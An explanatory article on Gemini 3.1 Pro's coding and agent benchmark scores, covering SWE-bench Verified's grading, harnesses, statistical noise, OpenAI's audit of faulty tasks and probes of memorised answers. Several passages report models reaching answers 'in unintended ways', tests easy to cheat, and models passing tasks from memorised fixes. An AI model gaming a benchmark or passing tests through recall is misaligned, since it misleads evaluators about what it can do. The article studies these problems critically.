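# Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on coding and agent benchmarks

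## The model, the tests and the dates

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a large language model that Google released on 19 February 2026. It accepts text, images, audio, video and code, and it produces text. Google offered it for complex work, including work as an agent, a model that uses tools and reads the results in a loop until it finishes a task. Developers support their claims about models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 code repair tasks, Google reported a score of 80.6%, just under the 80.8% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On APEX-Agents, a set of long office tasks from banking, consulting and law, Google reported that the model ranked first with 33.5%. Four days after the release, OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it, saying that many of its tests were faulty and that models had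 seen its answers.

Google built the model on Gemini 3 Pro, which it had released in preview on 18 November 2025. Outsiders know little about what changed. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), only refers readers to the older model's card for architecture, training data and hardware. The price stayed at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word). Claude Opus 4.6 started at $5 and $25, as TechInformed noted.

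Users can set how much Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons before it acts by choosing a thinking level, which some developers call effort. The levels are low, medium and high, and high is the default, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Google's score table compares Gemini at "High" with Claude at "Max" and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at "xhigh", but those settings may not use similar amounts of computation.

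"Preview" means that Google may still change the model and may limit its use more tightly than it would for a finished product. Google promised general availability "soon" in its launch announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Tuffin (2026) pointed out in *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* that on 30 September Google's documentation still listed the model as a preview and as the only Pro model open to new users.

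Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) appeared four days later, on 23 February, so Google chose its benchmarks before OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. Google's table also included SWE-bench Pro, the test that OpenAI went on to recommend instead. According to Google's release notes, the company shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview on 9 March and redirected its traffic to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

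Google has since released Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May, and the Gemini 4 family. It cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) called Carbon the company's strongest model. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 3rd of 161 models at its release and 38th of 240 by late November 2026, according to the group's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

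### One task, from bug report to score

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can repair real software. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project there has a repository, which holds its files and their history, and a list of issues, which are bug reports or requests for changes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes one of the tasks, which shows how the rest work.

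SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function called `kernS` that turns text into a mathematical expression. It crashed when a user gave it the fraction `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The user's issue consists of a title, the few lines of code that trigger the crash, and the error message that the variable `kern` was "referenced before assignment". This error means the program tried to use `kern` before giving it a value.

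SymPy's programmers fixed the bug in a pull request, GitHub's name for a proposed change to a project's code. The pull request contained a correction and a new test, a short piece of code that checks whether the function now works. The benchmark's builders kept the correction as the gold patch, the human-written reference answer, and set the test aside for grading. Then they restored the repository to its state just before the fix.

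The agent receives the issue text and the rewound repository, and has to find the fault itself. It usually starts by searching for `kernS`, running the user's example to reproduce the crash, and reading the function to find the path that skips the assignment. It then edits the files and submits the result.

Grading is automatic. A program runs two groups of hidden tests, which the agent never receives, on the edited code:

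- FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. For this task, the added line checks that `kernS`, given the user's text, returns `2*x/(x-1)`.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the original fix. They catch a repair that breaks something else in the library.

The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. A patch that fixes the crash but breaks an unrelated function scores zero, the same as an empty patch. The agent's code doesn't have to resemble the gold patch, because the grading program checks only what the code does. Each of the 500 tasks is worth 0.2 percentage points, which is also the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

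Most of the tasks are small. The developers who screened them estimated that an experienced engineer would need under fifteen minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45. All the tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, in unequal numbers. The web framework Django alone supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks in the original 2023 SWE-bench, from which the 500 were drawn (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). A high score is evidence about short repairs to well-known Python libraries, and claims about other languages or week-long projects need further evidence.

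The `kernS` task is well designed because its hidden test checks exactly what the user complained about. Other tasks in the original SWE-bench were much worse. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether he had missed something. The hidden test required the repaired function to issue a warning with exact wording, including the version numbers in which the setting became obsolete and would be removed. The project's programmers had agreed on that wording in their pull request discussion, which the agent doesn't see, so an agent could understand the problem perfectly and still fail.

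SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove such cases. OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem. That eliminated 68.3% of them. OpenAI chose the final 500 from the remainder, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could. It made the filter strict, accepting that some good tasks would be lost. In February 2026, OpenAI reopened the question of whether the filter had let bad tasks through.

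### Grading by rubric and by preference

Hidden tests work only where a program can check the answer. A legal memo or a financial model can't be checked the way a test checks that `kernS` returns the right fraction, so benchmarks of office work need another way to judge success.

One way to grade answers is with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each marked met or not met. For a memo on a takeover, the criteria might include the correct offer price and a mention of the clause that lets the buyer withdraw. APEX-Agents uses this method. A rubric can cover nearly any kind of work, but the score then depends on who wrote the criteria and who applies them. The marker is often a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* explains the methods behind the scores of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a specialised reasoning mode. It describes a related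 procedure for problems from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, in which Gemini itself marked the answers against reference solutions and outside experts then confirmed that the result was at gold-medal level. The outside check matters because a judge model can miss the same errors as the model it is judging, especially when both come from one developer.

Pairwise preference does without criteria. A judge receives two answers to the same request and picks the better one. On Arena, a public ranking site, users make this choice without knowing which model wrote which answer. A formula then converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If one model's rating is *D* points above another's, its expected share of wins is

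$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. The rating only compares models with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them does the job well. Google's table for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives percentages in most rows and Elo ratings in a few, including GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of professional tasks.

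The same work can score differently under different grading methods. Suppose two agents both repair `kernS`, one with a tidy two-line fix and the other with a clumsy rewrite of the whole function. Both patches pass the hidden tests. A rubric separates them only if it includes a criterion about unnecessary changes. A programmer comparing them side by side would probably choose the tidy one, but might be swayed by a more confident explanation attached to the worse patch. So when a model ranks high on one benchmark and low on another, the cause may be the grading as well as the tasks.

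### What else goes into a score

A language model needs other software to open a file or run a test. This software, called the harness or scaffold, gives the model tools, prompts and limits. Designing one involves many decisions, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows in describing the harness for its own runs. The model can type commands and edit files, taking one action at a time and then getting the output. After each turn, it also gets a reminder of its remaining token budget. Epoch AI instructs the model in the prompt not to change the existing tests. The model works in a sealed environment without network access, and Epoch AI has deleted the repository's history after the date of the issue because it contains the human fix. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, so its scores cover 484 tasks.

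These decisions can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, depending on the harness. Google evidently expected Gemini 3.1 Pro to be sensitive to its tools too. On launch day it released a second version of the model for agents that combine typed commands with a developer's own tools, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* warns that this version's quality may fluctuate on work that doesn't need them.

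A model's results also vary from one attempt to the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. Testers who run each task several times estimate it by averaging the tasks' success rates. Google's table labels its SWE-bench Verified row "single attempt", so the score does not come from generating several patches and submitting the best one.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall a fix that it could not have worked out, in which case its score overstates what it can do with new code. SWE-bench Verified is prone to contamination because its issues and their fixes were public on GitHub before they became a benchmark. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's knowledge runs to January 2025, so Google could have trained on the material,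 though this does not prove that it did. In the 2024 post that introduced the benchmark, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably been trained on some of the tasks.

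## The scores the developers reported

Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in a table beside those of five other models: its own Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The rows on coding and agent work are below. Figures are percentages except in the two Elo rows, and a dash marks a blank in Google's table. The last column, which is not in Google's table, shows Gemini 3.1 Pro's rank among the models with a score in that row.

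| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Place of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 80.6 | 76.2 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 80.0 | — | 2nd of 5 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set (code repair) | 54.2 | 43.3 | — | — | 55.6 | 56.8 | 3rd of 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus-2 harness (command-line tasks) | 68.5 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 54.0 | 64.7 | 1st of 6 |
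| Terminal-Bench 2.0, best other harness | — | — | — | — | 62.2 | 77.3 | — |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest problems), Elo | 2887 | 2439 | — | — | 2393 | — | 1st of 3 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59 | 56 | 47 | 52 | 52 | — | 1st of 5 |
| APEX-Agents (long office tasks) | 33.5 | 18.4 | — | 29.8 | 23.0 | — | 1st of 4 |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks), Elo | 1317 | 1195 | 1633 | 1606 | 1462 | — | 4th of 5 |
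| τ²-bench Retail (customer service) | 90.8 | 85.3 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 82.0 | — | 3rd of 5 |
| τ²-bench Telecom (technical support) | 99.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 99.3 | 98.7 | — | tied 1st of 5 |
| MCP Atlas (multi-step tool use) | 69.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 60.6 | — | 1st of 5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 85.9 | 59.2 | 74.7 | 84.0 | 65.8 | — | 1st of 5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads six of the twelve rows and shares first place in a seventh. It trails in both SWE-bench rows, GDPval-AA and the retail half of τ²-bench. The remaining row covers Terminal-Bench results with a harness other than Terminus-2, and Google listed scores there only for the two OpenAI models.

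Gemini 3.1 Pro's largest loss is on GDPval-AA, where Opus 4.6 is 289 Elo points ahead. By the Elo formula, judges would prefer Opus 4.6's work in about 84% of comparisons. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi credited Google for reporting the benchmarks that Opus 4.6 wins and for including Sonnet 4.6, which had been released two days earlier.

Ranking first means less when few competing models have scores. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the developers compare Gemini 3.1 Pro only with its predecessor and GPT-5.2. They list no Claude score for SWE-bench Pro, and they give GPT-5.3-Codex scores in only three rows, none of them for SWE-bench Verified.

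### Where the numbers come from

The model card refers readers to a separate methodology page for details of its methods. Google DeepMind's documents for three related models show how the company usually worked in these months: *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (2026) from February, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) from March and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) from May. Because they cover other models, they are only evidence of how Google probably tested Gemini 3.1 Pro.

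For all three documents, Google tested its own models and by default took rival models' scores from the rivals' own reports. Where a rival model had several reasoning settings, Google used the result for the highest setting if the rival had reported it.

The Opus 4.6 column fits this rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, has the same figures for SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, MCP Atlas, BrowseComp and both halves of τ²-bench. It also covers a multilingual version of SWE-bench but not SWE-bench Pro, which would explain the blank in that row.

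Some of the scores in Google's table come from outside Google. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran GDPval-AA. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 by about 144 points on that benchmark, and the gap in Google's table is also 144 points. Scores like these are easier to compare because one tester ran every model the same way.

Copying a rival's score can be fairer than rerunning the test, because Claude might have done worse in a harness designed for Gemini than with tools that suit it. But the copied scores in a row come from separate experiments with different harnesses, prompts and numbers of runs. Vals AI, another independent tester, notes that SWE-bench measures the harness and the model together, and that developers report it using different methods.

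A model's maximum setting does not always produce its best score. On MCP Atlas, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at maximum effort but 62.7% at the lower "high" setting, as Anthropic disclosed in a footnote. Google's table uses the 59.5%. With the higher Claude score, Gemini 3.1 Pro would still lead, but its margin over the second-placed model would shrink from 7.9 points to 6.5.

Copied scores also go out of date. On 6 March, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73%, after an improved check found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Google's table, which gives results as of February, has the older figure. The correction is 0.24 points, about the same as the gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-bench Verified.

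Reported scores can differ even for the same model and harness. Google DeepMind originally reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the Terminus-2 harness, but the table for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists the older model at 56.9% with the same harness. Anthropic also ran Gemini 3 Pro on this benchmark and got 56.2%.

In the Deep Think document, Google DeepMind says it left out some Claude results because the model returned empty answers, and one GPT-5.2 result because requests to OpenAI's servers kept timing out. A dash in the table is therefore not evidence that a model did badly.

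### What "single attempt" covers

Gemini 3.1 Pro's SWE-bench Verified score is labeled "single attempt", which Google DeepMind defines in the Flash-Lite document as allowing "no majority voting or parallel test-time compute". Majority voting means generating several answers and submitting the most common one. Parallel test-time compute means running several attempts at the same time and choosing or combining them.

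These methods can raise a score a lot. Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model, solved 59.6% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt and 67.2% with multiple attempts, a gain of 7.6 points. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in its thinking mode, rose from 27.6% to 44.9%, a gain of 17.3 points. The label on the new score means it doesn't include a gain of this kind.

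A single-attempt score can come from one run of the benchmark or be the average of several, so readers can't tell from the label how many times Google ran it. Google has probably reported an average this way before. The Gemini 2.5 table gives one model a single-attempt score of 48.9%, which would be 244.5 tasks out of 500. A single run can't produce half a task, so Google must have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.6% is exactly 403 tasks out of 500, which fits either a single run or an average.

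All three methodology documents state that Google averages several trials for "smaller benchmarks", without specifying whether SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, counts as one. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind no longer listed SWE-bench Verified. It reported an average of five runs on SWE-bench Pro, using an internal version of the harness from Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents. The term "single attempt" also doesn't specify which harness and prompt Google used for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or how much time or how many tokens each task could take.

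Anthropic disclosed more about its own run. Its score of 80.84% for Opus 4.6 is an average over 25 trials, or 12,500 attempts, at maximum effort with default sampling settings. For most of its other benchmarks, Anthropic averaged five trials.

### How much 0.2 points can mean

To judge whether a gap of one task in 500 matters, it helps to know how far each score could have moved by chance. The usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks in one pass, it is

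$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.806 \times 0.194}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 77% to 84%. Small benchmarks fare worse. One pass over the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a standard error of 4.9 points, more than Gemini's 3.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 there.

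Treating the two scores as unrelated would give their gap a standard error of 2.5 points. That is too pessimistic, because both models faced the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends a paired comparison, which works from the difference between the models on each task. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as

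$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

Here *d*ᵢ is model A's score on task *i* minus model B's, and *d̄* is the average of these differences. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, each difference is 1, 0 or −1. Tasks that both models solve or both fail contribute almost nothing. When the models' scores are nearly equal, the formula reduces to √*m*/*n*, where *m* is the number of tasks that only one model solves.

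Suppose that Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro get different results on 50 of the 500 tasks. The standard error of their gap is then √50/500, or about 1.4 points, which is seven times the gap. The 95% interval runs from a 3.0-point lead for Opus to a 2.6-point lead for Gemini. One model would have to solve about 32 of those 50 tasks for the gap to reach conventional significance.

The figure of 50 is an assumption, since the two companies' totals don't show which tasks each model solved, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. If each model attempts every task once and their totals differ by one task, they must disagree on at least one task, so the standard error is at least 0.2 points. A one-task lead is therefore at most one standard error from zero, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about two.

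The true uncertainty may be larger because the formula treats the tasks as independent. They come from only 12 projects, and a model that knows Django well will tend to do well on many Django tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends a different version of the standard error for questions that come in related groups. The calculation also assumes the tasks are sound and new to the models, which OpenAI soon disputed.

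Anthropic's 25 trials reduce only one of the two kinds of noise that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. Data noise arises from which questions are in the benchmark, so repeating the same 500 tasks can't remove it.

Someone who cares only about these 500 tasks can ignore data noise, but prediction noise alone is large enough to hide the gap. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. A model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible. *Engineering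 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating this range as a universal constant, because scores may vary by different amounts with other models and test conditions.

If the prediction noise in a single run of Opus 4.6 is roughly 1.5 points, averaging 25 runs cuts it to 0.3 points, which is still more than the gap to Gemini. The noise in the difference between the two scores would be about 0.4 points if Google also averaged 25 runs, and about 1.5 if Google ran the benchmark once. Each company would need about 300 runs to show that a gap of 0.24 points on these tasks was real. Showing that a 0.2-point gap holds for this kind of code repair in general would take a benchmark of about 96,000 tasks, if the models disagreed on a tenth of them.

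Prompts can also change the score. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 reached 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified with an extra paragraph in its prompt. In that paragraph, Anthropic told the model to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, to write its own tests before attempting the problem, to look for the root cause of a bug, and to cover every edge case.

The gain was 0.56 points, more than twice the gap to Gemini. Anthropic put the lower figure in its summary table, and Google copied it. If Anthropic had used the higher figure, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have appeared 0.8 points behind. The gain may be partly due to chance, since two 25-run averages can easily differ by 0.4 points. Gemini might also have improved with the same instructions.

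### Five models within 1.3 points

Five models from three developers scored within 1.3 points of each other, a difference of six or seven tasks. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, followed by Opus 4.6 with 80.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 80.6%, GPT-5.2 with 80.0% and Sonnet 4.6 with 79.6%. If the highest- and lowest-scoring models had different results on 50 tasks, the gap between them would be less than one standard error.

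Opus 4.5 had the top score on SWE-bench Verified, although Anthropic had already replaced it with Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as an upgrade in almost all cases, and most of its other results support this. It scored 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 59.8% for Opus 4.5, and 72.7%, compared with 66.3%, on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer with mouse and keyboard. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 0.1 points lower than Opus 4.5. Either the improvements didn't extend to short Python repairs, or the benchmark could no longer measure them.

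Larger gaps on the same benchmark can still be informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by 4.4 points, or 22 tasks. That is about three standard errors if the two models had different results on 50 tasks, and more than two if they had different results on 100. But some of the gain could come from the harness, the software around the model. Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 3 Pro already listed its 76.2% score, so Google probably reused that result, and it may have changed its harness before testing Gemini 3.1 Pro.

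The order within the group of five is only weak evidence of which model is better at such repairs. If we assume that any two models disagree on 50 tasks, and ignore differences in harness and prompt, someone with no prior opinion should conclude from the scores that Opus 4.6 has about a 56% chance of being better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chance that Opus 4.5, at the top of the group, is better than Sonnet 4.6, at the bottom, is about 82%. The scores are evidence that all five models could repair about four in five of these tasks under conditions their developers chose, but they give almost no reason to prefer Opus 4.6 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, or the reverse.

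## The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Comparing scores on SWE-bench Verified makes sense only if correct repairs pass the hidden tests and wrong ones fail. When OpenAI and the SWE-bench team screened the original tasks in 2024, they focused on whether correct repairs would pass. Three reviewers each rated every task from 0 to 3 on two faults: issue text too vague to work from, and FAIL_TO_PASS tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI counted a 2 or a 3 as serious. Reviewers could describe other defects, such as tests that are easy to cheat, in a free-text field, but they did not rate every task for them.

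At least one reviewer objected to the issue text in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. About 539 of the 1,699 tasks passed the screening, and the benchmark uses 500 of them. The screening did remove many bad tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one. Agents also did better among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the improvement came not only from dropping hard tasks. But the reviewers may not have worked with the twelve projects before, and a requirement hidden in a test file is easy to overlook.

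### Tests that reject correct repairs

Eighteen months later, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. It called these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" even for the most capable model or human.

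In 35.5% of the audited tasks, about 49, the tests were too narrow and enforced one way of writing the repair. One comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its pyreverse program draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. For the line `a: str = None`, he wanted the diagram to show that `a` is a string.

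A programmer could fix this in many ways. Pylint's own programmers added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file starts by importing a function with that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent reads the type hints correctly but gives its function a different name, or puts the code inside an existing function, the import fails and the agent gets no credit.

In another 18.8%, about 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for behaviour that the issue did not describe. The example here is from SymPy, the algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for solutions of

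$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

that is, for numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. A user noticed that the function misses a root when *a* is a multiple of *p*. With *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, both sides leave a remainder of 0 if *x* is 0, so 0 is a solution, yet the function did not return it. SymPy's programmers fixed this in a pull request that also closed two other issues and made the function work when *p* is not a prime number. The benchmark gives the agent only the report about the missing root and then runs the tests for all three issues. According to OpenAI, models often made the repair that the text describes and failed the other tests. The remaining 5.1%, about seven tasks, had faults of other kinds.

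Both examples had passed the 2024 screening, perhaps partly because of the number of reviewers. If one reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a given fault, three independent reviewers will all miss it about 22% of the time, but six will all miss it only about 5% of the time. Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound task, at least one of six will object to it 26% of the time. The result therefore depends on how sceptical the second team was in its checks.

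The figure of 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, which OpenAI chose for that reason. A good model is more likely to fail a faulty task than a sound one, so the figure can't be extended to all 500 tasks to conclude that 297 are faulty. For the other 362, o3's repeated success is evidence that the tests accept at least some repairs. It is weaker evidence that those tasks are fair, because o3 might have remembered what the tests required, and it is no evidence that the tests catch wrong repairs.

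### The 83.6% ceiling

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score

$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

In February 2026, the audit's findings looked like a good explanation for why the leading models had such similar scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.6% means it solved 403 tasks, only 15 fewer than the 418 that the audit did not fault. OpenAI noted that the best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

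The ceiling is not a hard limit, however. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that the company had identified as almost impossible. If they belong to the run behind GPT-5.2's reported 80.0%, the model solved 369 of the 418 other tasks and would have scored 73.8% without the 31. In that case, it also failed 49 apparently sound tasks, so faulty tests were not the only thing limiting its score.

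Later models scored far above 83.6%. The table lists scores that Anthropic reported in June 2026 and the fewest of the 82 faulty tasks that each model could have solved to reach its score. This minimum assumes that the model solved all 418 other tasks. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 500 | Fewest faulty tasks solved out of 82 |
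|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 403 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 469.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 475 | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 477.5 | 59.5 |

The task counts include halves because Anthropic averaged five trials. Mythos 5 must have solved at least 478 tasks in at least one trial, so at most 22 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are impossible. A model can therefore pass at least 60 of the 82 tasks that the engineers faulted.

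This surprised some observers. In the LessWrong discussion *claude mythos system card preview*, a commenter had assumed that scores would level off well below 100% and wasn't sure that 93.9% was possible. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks (25 to 50) contain errors, which would cap scores at 90 to 95%. Mythos 5's score is slightly above that range.

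One explanation is that the audit was too strict about what counts as nearly impossible. The engineers saw that the issue left out a requirement, but an agent may still guess it. The line of pylint's test file that imports `get_annotation` also imports `get_visibility`, so an agent that follows the same naming pattern has some chance of picking the right name. OpenAI conceded that some models might think of creating such a function. In the SymPy task, an unusually thorough agent might notice that `nthroot_mod` also fails for composite numbers and fix that too. It would then pass tests that other agents failed because they did only what the user asked.

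Another explanation is that the models' training data included information about what the tests require. OpenAI favoured this explanation for GPT-5.2, citing a Django task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The information about the parameter came from Django's release notes, or from text that repeated them.

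A model that passes this task from memory hasn't shown how it would handle a new issue, because the fix in the benchmark is the change that created `edit_only`. Someone repairing Django today can't look up the names its maintainers will choose next year. Whether relying on memory here is cheating is debatable, since a programmer who follows Django closely would also know about the parameter, and employers value that kind of knowledge.

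The later scores therefore refute the claim that the 82 tasks are impossible, but do little to refute the claim that they are unfair. If a test accepts only one of ten reasonable designs, an agent can pass it by luck, by unusual thoroughness or from memory, and a score of 95% doesn't show which of these happened. The later scores also mean that a fixed ceiling can't explain why the models of February 2026 nearly tied at 80%, since even the best of them could have solved more than 70 additional tasks.

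### Testing the models' memory

To find out how widely models had seen the benchmark, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task, GPT-5 received the ID, the issue text, the gold patch and the hidden tests. It then had 15 turns to get the same information from each model. It could rewrite its questions, change the model's general instructions or supply the opening words of the model's answer, adapting to what had worked in earlier turns.

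After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the target had produced and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5, the interrogator, had the answers and could have revealed them by accident, so a second judge checked each strong case for hints. OpenAI's staff then manually reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

The Gemini example is the most striking of these because the target received only the task's ID. The task concerns Django's username check, which used a pattern ending in `$`. In Python, `$` matches the end of a text but also the spot just before a final line break, so a username ending in a line break could pass the check. The gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end, in two places. Gemini 3 Flash Preview named the file, made both replacements, and gave the correct line numbers, but it got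 the issue's title slightly wrong.

Nobody could work that out from an ID, so the model had certainly seen the fix or a close copy of it. But memory should hardly matter on this task, because the issue text, as Gemini recalled it, gives the new pattern, and a competent agent could copy it from there. Recall shows that the model had seen a task, but measuring how many points recall adds would also require knowing which of the recalled tasks the model would have failed without it.

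OpenAI published an example for each target model but not the number of tasks each could recall. It had tried to leave out reasoning models and acknowledged that the three it chose probably differed in ability, so the results can't be used to rank the developers by contamination. The probe also did not cover Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. Other models from Google and Anthropic recalled fixes, and the companies may well have trained these two on much of the same public code. Both were therefore likely exposed, but the effect on their scores of 80.6% and 80.8% is unknown.

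OpenAI also stood to gain from replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, the harder test of code repair that it recommended. GPT-5.2 trailed Opus 4.5 by 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's models led on SWE-bench Pro in Google's table. That is a reason to examine the evidence closely, and much of it holds up. Readers can check the examples against public code, and OpenAI used its own model's behaviour as the first sign of contamination. Anthropic, which had no reason to help OpenAI and kept reporting the benchmark, also found signs of memorisation. OpenAI's motive matters more for its choice of replacement. The company said its probe found rarer and milder contamination on SWE-bench Pro, with no complete gold patch reproduced word for word.

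All the leading developers train on public code, so exposure may have raised their models' scores by about the same amount. If so, the scores would be too high but the ranking would still be correct. This argument may support Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4.4-point gain over Gemini 3 Pro, if Google trained both on similar data. It doesn't support the comparison with Opus 4.6, because the effects would have to match to within a single task, and one remembered parameter name could account for the whole gap.

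### How many points memory adds

Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorization on its own models' scores when it reported Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% in April 2026. A Claude model compared each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the submission was recalled from memory. It looked for signs such as identical comments, or identical code where other solutions were possible, and was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for long stretches of copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic excluded the task for all the models and compared their scores again.

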